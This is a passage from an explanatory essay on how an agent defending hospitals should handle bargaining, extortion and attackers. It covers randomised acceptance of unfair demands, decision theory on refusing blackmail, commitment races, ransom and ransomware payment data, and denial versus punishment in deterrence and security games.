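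### Splitting what both sides have a claim to

Suppose two sides can split $10 if they agree and get nothing if they don't. The agent thinks $5 each is fair, but the other side demands $7. If the agent accepts demands like this, it gets $3 each time and others learn to demand $7. If it rejects every offer below $5, both sides get nothing even when the other side honestly believes its fair share is $5.01.

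In *Ultimatum Game* (2016), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a middle course. The agent accepts an unfair split only some of the time, just rarely enough that the demander gains nothing by asking for too much. Suppose the fair share is 5 and the agent accepts a demand for 7 with probability p. The demander gets 7p on average, which must be less than 5, so p must be below 5/7, or about 71 per cent. In general, p must be below f/d, where f is the fair share and d is the demand. In Yudkowsky's example, the responder accepts an offer of $4 out of $10 about 83 per cent of the time. The proposer then expects $4.98 instead of the $5 from a fair split, and the responder expects $3.32.

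In a real dispute, the agent has to apply the rule to what each side gains over its disagreement point. In the lawsuit, each side can get 40 by going to court, so a settlement creates a gain of 20, and a fair split gives each side 10 of it. If the supplier demands 57, it is asking for 17 of that gain, and the agent should accept less than 10/17 of the time, or about 59 per cent. An agent that compared the totals instead would accept 50/57 of the time, or about 88 per cent. Because the supplier still gets 40 from the court whenever the agent refuses, it would then expect about 55 from the unfair demand, which is more than the 50 it would get from a fair split.

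People playing for real money punish low offers harder than this. In one set of results that Yudkowsky cites, where players split $10, responders accepted 96 per cent of $5 offers, 79 per cent of $4 offers and 45 per cent of $3 offers. A proposer therefore kept $4.80 on average by offering $5, but $3.15 by offering $3. He suggests that this severity may make sense when some people give in easily. Suppose most responders accept 70 per cent of $3 offers, which makes each offer worth $4.90 to the proposer, but more than one responder in 14 accepts 90 per cent, which makes it worth $6.30. A proposer who cannot tell them apart does better by offering everyone $3 than by offering $5 and having it accepted. So the hospital agent may have to refuse more often if other hospitals give in easily.

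A practical drawback of randomising is that the other side may not believe the agent's coin was fair. Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) describes an earlier version of the idea that doesn't use chance. The agent accepts less than its fair share only if the other side also ends up with less than its fair share. If the fair outcome is 100 each, the agent might go down to 98 for itself and 99 for the other side, then to 96 and 98. In the dispute with the supplier, the agent could accept a settlement that favours the supplier but place a smaller order next year. Yudkowsky warns that the agent must count the other side's outside opportunities, so this works only if the supplier can't replace the lost business.

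Both versions assume that the other side adjusts its demands to how the agent responds. Against an opponent who always demands 7, an agent following the rule accepts 70 per cent of the time and gets 2.1 on average, compared with 3 if it always accepted. Its refusals destroy three-tenths of the total on average without changing the opponent's demand. With an opponent who does adapt, the agent gets 5 under the rule, but only 3 if it is known to accept everything. Compared with always accepting, the rule therefore gains 2 with each opponent who adapts and loses 0.9 with each who doesn't, so it does better overall if at least 32 per cent of opponents adapt.

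The agent should also ask where the adversary's rigidity came from. Yudkowsky imagines a robot whose code rejects any offer below $9 out of $10. If someone designed it that way to get more money, the other player should offer $9 at most 55 per cent of the time, because otherwise everyone would build such robots. But nobody should refuse to harvest a field because its yield is unfairly small. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* similarly argues that if giving way to a boulder does not cause anybody to throw more of them, it is sensible to get out of the way. The hospital agent could therefore meet the condition of an old program that nobody profits from, but should be much more reluctant if the program sends the money to its author.

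### When a threat pays

Extortion can be treated as a split in which the other side's fair share is zero. The rule above then says never to accept, except that making threats has costs of its own. Suppose the attacker demands 7. Preparing the threat costs the attacker 1, and carrying it out costs another 2. If the agent pays, the attacker ends up with 6. If the agent refuses and the attacker goes ahead, the attacker loses 3. When the agent gives in with probability p, the attacker can expect

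6p − 3(1 − p) = 9p − 3,

which is above zero only if p is more than one third. An agent that gave in 30 per cent of the time would in theory be as unattractive to this attacker as one that never gave in. It would also lose less to attackers who strike regardless. If the attack does 10 in damage, its average loss would be 9.1 instead of 10.

But the threshold depends heavily on the attacker's costs, which the agent doesn't know. If the ransom is r, preparation costs k and carrying out the threat costs c, a threat is profitable when p is above (k + c)/(r + c). The ransom is 7 throughout the table.

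| Attacker | Cost of preparing | Cost of carrying out | A threat pays if the agent gives in more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1 | 2 | 33% of the time |
| Bluffer who walks away when refused | 1 | 0 | 14% of the time |
| Automated attack | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3% of the time |
| Attack that would badly hurt the attacker too | 1 | 50 | 89% of the time |
| Thief who can sell the records for 2 after a refusal | 1 | −2 | Pays even if the agent never gives in |

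When an attack would ruin both sides, the agent can give in often and still leave the attacker no profit. When mass attacks are automated, the agent can give in only very rarely before they become profitable, so it gains little by paying occasionally instead of never. The thief in the last row would take the records even if no hospital ever paid, so no policy on ransoms will stop the theft. The hospitals can only make the records harder to steal or less valuable.

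### The case for never giving in

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a case much like the hospitals'. A researcher obtains the source code of an AI agent that trades on the stock market and can predict from it what the agent will do. He has a virus that would cost him and the agent $150 million each. Once he releases it, it will stop only if the agent pays $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is quite sure the agent will pay.

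Under causal decision theory, the standard account of rational choice, an agent picks the act with the best effects from now on. Once the virus is out, paying loses $100 million and refusing loses $150 million, so the agent pays. The researcher can predict this, so he releases the virus. If he had known the agent would refuse, he would never have made the demand. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that we should judge an agent by its policy, meaning what it would do in each situation, because other people act on what they expect that policy to be.

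*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) offers a rule for choosing this way. The agent treats its decision as the output of a procedure that the predictor is also modelling. If the procedure outputs "pay", the researcher expects payment and releases the virus, but if it outputs "refuse", he expects a refusal and doesn't release it. Refusing is therefore better, and the agent refuses even after a demand has arrived.

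The argument holds even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the researcher's prediction is right with probability a. An agent that always pays receives the demand with probability a and loses 100a on average, in millions of dollars. An agent that always refuses receives the demand only when the prediction is wrong, and loses 150(1 − a) on average. Refusing is better if the prediction is right more than 60 per cent of the time. With a ransom of 7 and damage of 10, the threshold is about 59 per cent. If attackers choose victims with little regard to whether they will pay, this argument gives a single hospital group no reason to refuse.

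Agents can also lose money by misjudging what a payment does. In another example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an honest predictor knows whether a woman's house has termites that would do $1 million of damage. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. If she treats paying as evidence about the termites, she pays, because people who get the letter and pay have none. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites, and anyone who knows how she reasons can keep taking her money.

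An agent that follows causal decision theory can get most of the benefit of refusing by committing to refuse in advance. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* suggests that an AI could publicly change its goals so that giving in to blackmail would itself be a large loss. Soares and Fallenstein show why timing matters with a version in which a researcher copies the agent's code before the agent has a chance to change itself. A causal reasoner concludes that committing now won't influence the researcher's prediction, because it can't change the copy, so it stays vulnerable. A hospital group would be in a similar position if an attacker had stolen last year's negotiating instructions, which allowed payment. The group should adopt its policy before anyone has a reason to study it.

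A policy of refusal also differs from the madman strategy. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes refusing blackmail as building a reputation for following a systematic rule rather than for useful irrationality. A reputation for following a rule avoids one of the problems McManus found with apparent madness, because an opponent who knows the rule also knows that the agent will not attack without cause and will honour a fair deal.

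A policy of never paying is hardest to keep when lives are at risk. If a hospital group announces that it will pay only when patients could die, attackers have a reason to target intensive care instead of the booking system. But if it makes no exception, few attackers will believe that it would let patients die over a sum it could afford. The group can make the policy more believable by giving its AI agent no access to money, and by keeping enough equipment working without the network that refusing would not put lives at risk.

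Proving a policy to another AI system might be easier than proving it to a criminal, but it is still hard. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, notes that early work imagined AI systems reading each other's source code, but systems built with current methods may be as hard to read as brains. She considers alternatives, such as a much more capable arbitrator that checks everyone's intentions, or chains of trust in which two systems that cannot judge each other rely on a third that both know. The arbitrator could take more resources than it is worth. Any of these methods would also let an extortionist prove that a threat was real.

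### When the other side has already committed

A refusal policy prevents threats only if potential attackers know about it and adjust. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, considers overlooking this the most important mistake in the optimistic view. An attacker may already have committed to a threat while expecting a different policy. Suppose the attacker thought half of all hospitals would pay. With the figures above, threatening looked worth 1.5 on average, so the attacker installed a program that would erase the records automatically. The program then reaches a hospital group that never pays. The attacker loses 3 and the hospitals lose 10, although both chose sensibly given what they believed.

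The attacker could have waited to learn the group's policy, but waiting could have put it at a disadvantage. The agent refuses to let its own policy depend on the attacker's demands because doing so would make the agent exploitable. DiGiovanni asks why the agent should expect the attacker to reason any differently. An extortionist may believe that most victims will comply with an unconditional demand, and so avoid learning anything that would weaken the demand.

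He raises a related problem with Yudkowsky's descending series of offers. Once both sides have agreed to use it, neither gains by exaggerating. But one side may refuse to take part because it thinks the other would back down anyway, or because it fears the other will ask for more once there is no longer a risk of a damaging fight. A promise not to ask for more is hard to check, because it concerns what someone would have done in circumstances that never arose.

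*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gave the general problem its name. It describes agents that choose only by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to yield, and they yield to anyone who has already made a credible threat. Each therefore wants to commit first, even before it has thought carefully, and two such agents can commit to incompatible demands.

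This can happen even if both sides only want to protect themselves from bullying. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each decide to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but one defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution picks the split that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units, but A can use at most 6. The Nash solution gives each side 5. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, A gets 3.75 and B gets 6.25, because each then has 62.5 per cent of its maximum. If A insists on 5 and B on 6.25, their demands add up to 11.25 units, and each regards the other as the bully.

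Kokotajlo expects such commitments to be easier for AI systems than for people, since an AI system might only have to change its code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't bind herself to do it. He is not certain that the problem is serious, and DiGiovanni expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. Fair demands are less risky than aggressive ones because more opponents will accept them.

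Updateless agents can still face this problem, though some people hope they will escape it. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned about its present situation, so it does not need to rush into crude or thoughtless commitments. But two updateless agents that both ignore each other's demands are back in the game of Chicken, as DiGiovanni points out, and they may have started with different beliefs about who would swerve. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* gave a more confident answer, but in April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster. The two sides could also agree to a delay before any commitment becomes binding, or adopt safe Pareto improvements, which make a clash less harmful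 without settling who gets what.

If an attacker has already committed and paying would end the attack, the hospital agent loses 3 more by refusing than by paying, because the damage is 10 and the ransom is 7. It can recover that 3 only by deterring future attacks. If each future attack would cost the hospitals 7, paying is the worse choice when every seven payments bring more than three extra attacks. Whether payments have that large an effect is an empirical question.

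### What ransoms for hostages have done

The longest record of concessions to adversaries comes from kidnapping. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*, compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they conceded. They estimated that kidnappers' negotiating successes encouraged between 64 and 87 per cent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group.

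Mellon, Bergen and Sterman (2017) reached a different conclusion in *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a report for the think tank New America. They found no sign that kidnappers took a disproportionate number of hostages from countries that paid ransoms. But jihadist groups released roughly four in five of their European hostages and only about one in four Americans, whose government refused to make concessions.

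Both findings could be true. A kidnapper who seizes a foreigner on a road may not know the captive's nationality, let alone the government's policy, so refusing to pay does little to protect that country's citizens in particular. A ransom still pays for weapons and recruits, and the group learns that kidnapping works. One country's payments may therefore endanger citizens of every country, and a comparison between nationalities would not show this.

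The evidence has other weaknesses. Governments that pay usually deny it, so it is hard to tell which countries pay. Kidnappings also rise and fall with wars and with the number of foreigners in dangerous places. The difference in survival may partly reflect the kidnappers' aims, since a group that wants to kill Americans for propaganda would not necessarily have released them for ransom. For the hospital agent, the studies support the idea that paying ransoms helps the trade grow, but they offer weaker support for the idea that its own refusal will keep it safe.

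### Fewer victims pay, but attacks continue

Ransomware gangs attack far more often than kidnappers do, and several companies publish the share of victims who pay. Their figures differ widely because they count different victims. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* uses figures from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025* uses figures from Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims and published later results in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). The security company Sophos surveyed organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees for *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026). *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports on the negotiations of GuidePoint, another security company.

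| Figures from | Period | Victims counted | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, in Computing | 2025 | Victims of claimed attacks | 28.8% |
| Coveware, in SecurityWeek | July–September 2025 | Coveware's cases | 23% |
| Coveware | April–June 2026 | Its cases of data theft without encryption | 15% |
| Sophos | Year before early 2026 | 1,214 organisations whose data attackers encrypted | 48% |
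| GuidePoint, in Hinton | July–September 2026 | 29 negotiations | Just under 21% |

Most of these rates have fallen. The Chainalysis rate was 78.9 per cent in 2022 and 63.8 per cent in 2024. GuidePoint's was 50 per cent a year earlier, though its latest figure represents only about six paying clients, and the company handles unusually severe cases. Sophos has found much less change, with an average of 50 per cent over four years.

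Three counts put ransomware attacks at a record in the third quarter of 2026. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports 2,627 claimed attacks and a significant rise in health care. GuidePoint counted 2,760 victims, and *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports 2,830. If gangs responded quickly to refusals, attacks should have fallen as fewer victims paid.

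These counts do not refute the theory, partly because the companies count the names that gangs publish, which are typically those of victims who have not paid. More refusals therefore mean more names. If gangs attack 1,000 organisations and half pay, 500 names appear. If only 21 per cent pay, 790 appear, a rise of 58 per cent with no increase in attacks.

Attacks may also still be profitable. GuidePoint's clients who paid a ransom paid $321,000 on average, up from $240,000. Across all its cases, the average was about $66,000 per victim, down from $120,000 a year earlier. Income per victim has nearly halved, but it would still cover the cost of a cheap attack. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) cites a Chainalysis estimate that victims paid roughly $820 million in 2025, down only 8 per cent from the year before because those who paid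 handed over more.

Stopping an extortion campaign by refusing to pay can require almost every victim to refuse. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how the CL0P gang stole data from more than 100 organisations in 2021 through a single flaw in file-transfer software. An exploit for such a flaw reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware estimates that close to a quarter of the victims paid, for a total of tens of millions. If the gang spent $300,000 to reach 100 victims and each payment was $400,000, one payment would have been enough to make a profit.

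A lower payment rate does not prove that victims have become more determined to refuse, either. Sophos found that 66 per cent of organisations whose data was encrypted restored it from backups, up from 54 per cent a year earlier, and a victim with working backups has less to lose by refusing. Coveware credits police, defenders and lawyers for part of the decline. More gangs now steal data without encrypting anything, and victims are less willing to pay for a promise to delete stolen data.

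That reluctance is justified. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026, attackers stole customer records through the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a separate criminal group had samples of it. Coveware concludes that advisers had trusted the gangs' incentive to keep their word but had no way to check whether they did. *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), also by Coveware, draws the same lesson from the leak it discusses. The hospital agent can test a decryption key on one file before paying, but it can never verify that a thief has deleted every copy of the patient records. It therefore has a strong reason to refuse to pay for deletion, even if it would consider paying for a key.

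### Bans on paying

A hospital group that refuses to pay bears the full damage, while most of the benefit goes to other potential victims, because gangs respond to how often victims pay in general. Each group therefore has a reason to pay and hope that others refuse. A legal ban lets all of them commit to refusing at once. North Carolina and Florida have barred public bodies from paying ransoms since 2022, and the British government announced in July 2025 that it would ban payments by public bodies, including the National Health Service.

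Italy tried something similar against kidnapping in 1991, with a law that let the authorities freeze the assets of victims' families. Kidnappings for ransom became rare over the following years, but they had already fallen a long way from their peak in the late 1970s, and policing had changed too. A ban also gives families a reason to hide the crime and pay in secret, which lowers the official count without preventing kidnappings. Bans on ransomware payments are hard to evaluate for the same reason. A gang abroad may not know about a state's law, or may move on to private hospitals, which are still allowed to pay.

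The earlier figures give a rough standard for judging a ban. If every hospital would otherwise pay 7, and an attack on a hospital that cannot pay does 10 in damage, the ban has to prevent more than 30 per cent of attacks for hospitals as a group to be better off. If only half would have paid, the average loss without a ban is 8.5, and the threshold falls to 15 per cent.

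## Choosing between making attacks fail and threatening punishment

Refusing to pay makes extortion unprofitable, but some attackers do not want money, and some gangs attack anyway. Against them, the hospital agent can use deterrence by denial, which means making attacks fail, or deterrence by punishment, which means threatening consequences. Backups, monitoring and investigators are all paid for from the same budget, so the agent has to work out where the money does the most good.

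### The attacker's calculation

Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds, B the value of success to the attacker, c the cost of trying, q the chance of punishment and L the loss if punished. On average the attack is worth

pB − c − qL.

If staying away is worth zero, an attacker who weighs consequences attacks when this figure is positive. Denial lowers p, and punishment raises q or L.

Suppose half of all attacks succeed, an attempt costs 1, and the attacker has a 30 per cent chance of losing 20 to the police and courts. For a criminal who values success at 10, the attack is worth 5 − 1 − 6 = −2, so the criminal stays away. For someone who values success at 100, the same attack is worth 50 − 1 − 6 = 43. These defences and penalties deter only people who value success at less than 14.

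To stop the attacker with B = 100 by denial alone, keeping the current threat of punishment, the hospital group would have to reduce the chance of success to below 0.07. To stop the same attacker by punishment alone, it would have to raise the loss from 20 to more than 163. If the attacker does not mind prison at all, L is zero and the chance of success would have to fall below 0.01. For this reason, as Trager and Zagorcheva point out, a sufficiently motivated adversary can defeat both kinds of deterrence.

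Deterrence depends on how the attacker sees each quantity in the formula. Doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect in the formula as doubling the penalty, but Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, concludes from research on rule-breaking that the perceived certainty of punishment matters most. The hospital group would therefore do better to help the police trace attackers than to lobby for longer sentences. Tyler adds that deterrence works but takes a lot of resources to produce small gains in compliance.

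Attackers are hard to trace when they hide behind other people's computers. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) study a defender who sees only an unreliable signal of who attacked. They find that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, it encourages the others to attack too, because it becomes the natural suspect for every attack and they can strike with less fear of blame.

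Every threat needs a matching assurance that the attacker won't be punished if it stays away. Suppose the agent accuses people on such thin evidence that the criminal has a 20 per cent chance of losing 20 even without attacking. Attacking then adds only 10 percentage points to the risk, so the threat subtracts 2 from the value of an attack, not 6. Attacking is now worth 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 more than staying away, so the criminal goes ahead. In a Cold War example from Trager and Zagorcheva, extra nuclear weapons could make a promise not to strike first less believable, which gives the other side a reason to strike first.

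### What denial does when deterrence fails

Suppose a successful attack does 100 in damage to the hospitals. If better protection cuts the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1, the attacker with B = 100 still expects to gain 3 and still attacks, but average damage falls from 50 to 10. If the group instead triples the penalty to 60, the attacker still expects to gain 31, and average damage stays at 50. States also value denial because it helps even when it fails to deter. War on the Rocks' *Kill ’Em All?* notes that the ability to protect allies may deter an attack, and may win the war quickly if deterrence fails.

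Some forms of denial also lower B. If the hospitals have working backups, an intruder can still encrypt the patient records, but the records are less useful for extortion, and an attacker who wanted the hospitals to lose them fails.

Denial deters less when each attempt costs the attacker little. An attacker who can try seven times, with an independent 10 per cent chance each time, has a 52 per cent chance of getting in at least once. If each attempt costs only 0.01 and nobody is ever punished, the chance of success would have to fall below 0.001 to discourage even the criminal with B = 10. Punishment helps here because the risk of being caught also grows with repeated attempts. At 30 per cent per attempt, it reaches 92 per cent over seven attempts. But if the attempts come from an automated program whose owner nobody can find, punishment adds nothing, and the agent can only limit the damage.

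Denial can also slow legitimate users, a delay that does not appear in a security budget. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) models defences that slow an intruder moving through a network, and limits their total amount because of this effect on legitimate users. In a hospital, a login check that delays an intruder also delays a nurse who needs a patient's chart.

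### The defender's calculation

An attacker is responsive if a believable threat of punishment would stop them. A criminal who pretends to be irrational is usually responsive. A program that follows a fixed rule is not, and a person who wants the harm itself may not be.

Suppose again that an attack succeeds half the time and does 100 in damage. Denial costs 10 and cuts the chance of success to 0.1. If it deters nobody, the hospitals lose 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20, whoever the attacker is. A threat of punishment costs nothing if the attacker is responsive, because the attack never comes. If the attacker is unresponsive, the hospitals lose 50 to the attack on average and spend another 20 carrying out the punishment, which makes 70. If r is the chance that the attacker is responsive, the threat loses 70(1 − r) on average, and denial is better when

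20 < 70(1 − r), or r < 5/7, about 71 per cent.

An agent that is 60 per cent sure it faces a responsive criminal should therefore still choose denial, which loses 20, over a threat, which loses 28 on average. More generally, if D is the damage, k the cost of denial, s the cost of carrying out the punishment, and p₀ and p₁ the chances of success without and with denial, the threshold is

r = 1 − (k + p₁D) / (p₀D + s).

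| Change to the example | Loss with denial | Loss if a threat fails | Denial is better if r is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 70 | 71% |
| Denial costs 30 | 40 | 70 | 43% |
| A successful attack does 30 in damage | 13 | 35 | 63% |
| Carrying out the punishment costs 100 | 20 | 150 | 87% |
| Five separate attackers, one defence covers all | 60 | 350 | 83% |
| Twenty clinics, each needing its own defence, one attack | 210 | 70 | No value of r |

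The last two rows differ because of how the group pays for protection. A shared set of offline backups limits the damage from every attack, so it becomes more worthwhile as attacks increase. If attackers can choose among many clinics and each clinic needs its own protection, denial becomes too expensive, while a single threat covers all of them. Punishment does best when defences are expensive, when a cheap attack could come from many directions, and when the likely attackers are people whom the police can find and who have something to lose. For example, if the main danger is hospital employees misusing their access, and a threat of dismissal and prosecution would deter 95 per cent of them, the group loses an average of 3.5 with the threat and 20 with denial.

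The example makes two assumptions that favour punishment. It assumes that denial deters nobody. If denial deterred every responsive attacker, as punishment does, the threshold would rise to 83 per cent. It also assumes that punishment deters every responsive attacker. If punishment deterred only four in five of them, and denial still deterred nobody, the threshold would be 89 per cent.

The agent will rarely know r precisely, and denial is the safer choice when it does not. If the agent chooses denial and the attacker turns out to be responsive, it loses 20 more than it would have with a threat, but if it relies on a threat and the attacker turns out to be unresponsive, it loses 50 more than it would have with denial.

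### Dividing a budget between the two

The hospital group can also combine denial with a threat. In the example, it then spends 10 on denial, and an unresponsive attacker does 10 in damage on average and costs 20 to punish, so the expected total is 10 + 30(1 − r). This is lower than the total for either denial or a threat alone only if r is between 67 and 75 per cent. If punishing costs only 5, perhaps because the group just has to hand its evidence to the police, the range widens to between 33 and 75 per cent.

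Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, works out the best division for a state facing a possible aggressor. The state splits a fixed military capacity between D, forces that could defeat an invasion, and P, weapons that could only hurt the aggressor's civilians. The aggressor compares the expected value of war with the value of peace, which the defender does not know exactly. With the numbers Nakao uses as an illustration, where the aggressor's own forces have a strength of 2, the probability of peace works out as

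D³ / (D³ + 8) + 0.2P.

A state with a capacity of 1 has an 11 per cent chance of peace if it spends everything on denial and a 20 per cent chance if it spends it all on punishment. With a capacity of 2, the chance is 50 per cent for denial and 40 per cent for punishment. With a capacity of 4, the state does best by putting 2.86 into denial and the rest into punishment, which gives a 97 per cent chance of peace, compared with 89 per cent for denial alone.

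The pattern arises because added strength doesn't raise the chance of winning a battle evenly. A small army has almost no chance against a much larger one, so the first units of denial achieve little. Extra units matter most when the two sides are close in strength, and they add little again once the defender is nearly sure to win. Each unit of punishment, however, does the attacker the same amount of harm. Weak defenders should therefore rely on punishment alone, medium-strength ones on denial alone, and strong ones on both. Nakao's examples are North Korea and terrorist groups for the weak, Germany, Italy and Japan for the medium-strength, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council for the strong.

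The advice to weak defenders does not apply against an unresponsive adversary. In Nakao's model, punishment follows any attack and hurts every aggressor. If the aggressor does not care about punishment, the term 0.2P disappears and only denial is left, however little it achieves. A small clinic that cannot afford proper defences would do better to share the hospital group's defences than to buy a few of its own. The main version of the model counts only whether war occurs, so it leaves out any reduction in damage from denial. However, Nakao finds similar results in an extension where the outcome of the war matters.

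Putting everything into one kind of defence is also the best choice in other models. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) divides a budget between detecting attacks on the financial system and preventing them, and finds that all of it should go to prevention once the attacker's capability passes a certain level. That result depends on detection deflecting attacks in ways that add to the most extreme losses. The model also treats the attacker's capability as fixed.

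Spending on denial can even weaken a threat of punishment. Di Lonardo, Kavakli and Tyson, in *Denial and Punishment in Deterrence*, point out that leaders who do not intend to retaliate can hope to prevent attacks only by building defences. An adversary who sees the defences may therefore conclude that retaliation is unlikely. Suppose the hospital group buys a poor protection system that cuts the chance of success only from 0.5 to 0.4, but the criminal with B = 10 takes the purchase as a sign that the group will not prosecute and lowers q from 0.3 to 0.1. The value of the attack rises from −2 to 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. If the system had cut the chance of success to 0.1, the attack would still have been worth −2, even with q at 0.1. The danger therefore comes from defences whose benefits are uncertain, and it matters only for adversaries who were paying attention to the threat of punishment.

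### Spreading protection over several targets

Once the agent has decided how many resources to devote to denial, it must choose what to protect. Researchers study this problem with security games, in which a defender commits to a way of distributing limited protection and an attacker observes it before picking a target.

Suppose the hospital group has one security team, which can watch one system each night and stops any attack on that system. Success against the patient records is worth 10 to the attacker, and success against the laboratory system is worth 4. If the team always watches the records, the attacker takes the laboratory and gets 4. If the team divides its nights equally, the attacker goes for the records and gets 5 on average. The team does best by making the two targets equally tempting. If it watches the records with probability x, this requires

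10(1 − x) = 4x,

which gives x = 10/14, or about 0.71, and leaves about 0.29 for the laboratory. Either target is then worth 2.86 to the attacker.

The team watches the records five nights in seven on average and the laboratory two nights in seven, but it must draw lots each evening. If it watched the records every night from Monday to Friday, an attacker who noticed would strike the laboratory on a Tuesday and get the full 4. The defence still works if the attacker knows the proportions, as long as nobody can predict the choice on a given night.

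*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives a method for larger problems. The method adds coverage to the most tempting target until it is no more tempting than the next, then adds coverage to both, and continues in this way until the protection runs out. In the hospital example, a third system worth 2 gets no protection because the attacker already prefers the other two. If the third system were worth 4, the best coverage would be 0.67 for the records and 0.17 for each of the others, and the attacker would get 3.33.

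Their method also lets a defender combine denial with punishment. In one of their examples, the attacker gains 30 by hitting an unprotected target and loses 10 by hitting a protected one. Protecting the target 75 per cent of the time reduces the attacker's average gain to zero. Without the penalty for being caught, the defender would have to protect it all the time to achieve this.

Police at Los Angeles International Airport used an earlier method of this kind to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols. Kiekintveld and his co-authors also wanted to schedule officers for the US Federal Air Marshal Service, which could not cover all 27,000 domestic flights a day. There are about 17 trillion ways to assign 10 officers to 100 flights, so their methods calculate how often to cover each flight without listing the combinations.

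The gain from good allocation can be large. In a randomly generated game in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026), the best allocation cut the defender's expected loss by about 80 per cent compared with spreading protection evenly. However, a single random game is weak evidence of the typical gain.

Randomising is useful only against attackers who adapt. Shan and Zhuang (2013) therefore drop the usual assumption that every attacker adapts, in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*. Suppose some attacks on the hospitals come from a program that picks one of the two systems at random, regardless of what the team does. The hospitals lose 10 when an attack on the records succeeds and 4 when an attack on the other system does. Against the program alone, the team should watch the records every night, which cuts the average loss to 2. It should still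 do so if fewer than 43 per cent of attackers adapt. Above that share, it should go back to watching the records five nights in seven.

### Misjudging what the attacker values

These calculations require an estimate of what each target is worth to the attacker, which may have little to do with its worth to the hospitals. An extortionist wants whatever the hospitals will pay most to recover, but the intruder who objects to animal research may care only about one laboratory.

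*End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) shows that with two targets, the attacker strikes the one whose value the defender underestimated. Suppose the true values are still 10 and 4, and the hospitals lose whatever the attacker gains.

| The agent's estimate (records, laboratory) | Coverage | Attacker's choice | Average loss |
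|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 4 (correct) | 0.71 and 0.29 | Either | 2.86 |
| 12 and 2 | 0.86 and 0.14 | Laboratory | 3.43 |
| 8 and 6 | 0.57 and 0.43 | Records | 4.29 |

The two wrong estimates are equally far from the truth, but underestimating the more valuable target does more harm. If the hospitals would suffer equally from losing either system, overestimating that target does more harm instead. With estimates of 12 and 2, the attacker picks the laboratory and succeeds 86 per cent of the time. With 8 and 6, the attacker picks the records, which are better protected, and succeeds only 43 per cent of the time. So the agent cannot rely on a simple rule such as always overestimating the more valuable target.

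A defender can misjudge how much an attacker values each target and still choose the best defence. In an example from Perrault and his co-authors, the attacker values three targets at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A defender who believes the values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 still chooses the best coverage, which is half for each of the first two. The researchers therefore train a model of the attacker to reduce the defender's losses directly, even if it predicts the attacker's behaviour less accurately overall. In tests with data from human players, the resulting defences were clearly better in most comparisons with 24 targets, but with eight targets the advantage was mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

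An agent facing a new attacker has no such data. *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* gives a method for defenders who know only a range for each of the attacker's values. The method finds the coverage with the best worst-case outcome for the defender, considering every target the attacker might prefer if their values fall within those ranges.

When the ranges are wide, the agent can set its coverage using only its own losses. If the hospitals would lose 10 from an attack on the records and 4 from one on the laboratory, coverage of 0.71 and 0.29 limits the average loss to about 2.86, whatever the attacker wants and even if it picks at random. With good information, the agent could do better. If it knew that the intruder cared only about the laboratory, it could watch the laboratory every night and lose nothing. The tests for telling adversaries apart therefore help the agent decide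 what to protect, even when no deal is possible.

### When protection moves the attack elsewhere

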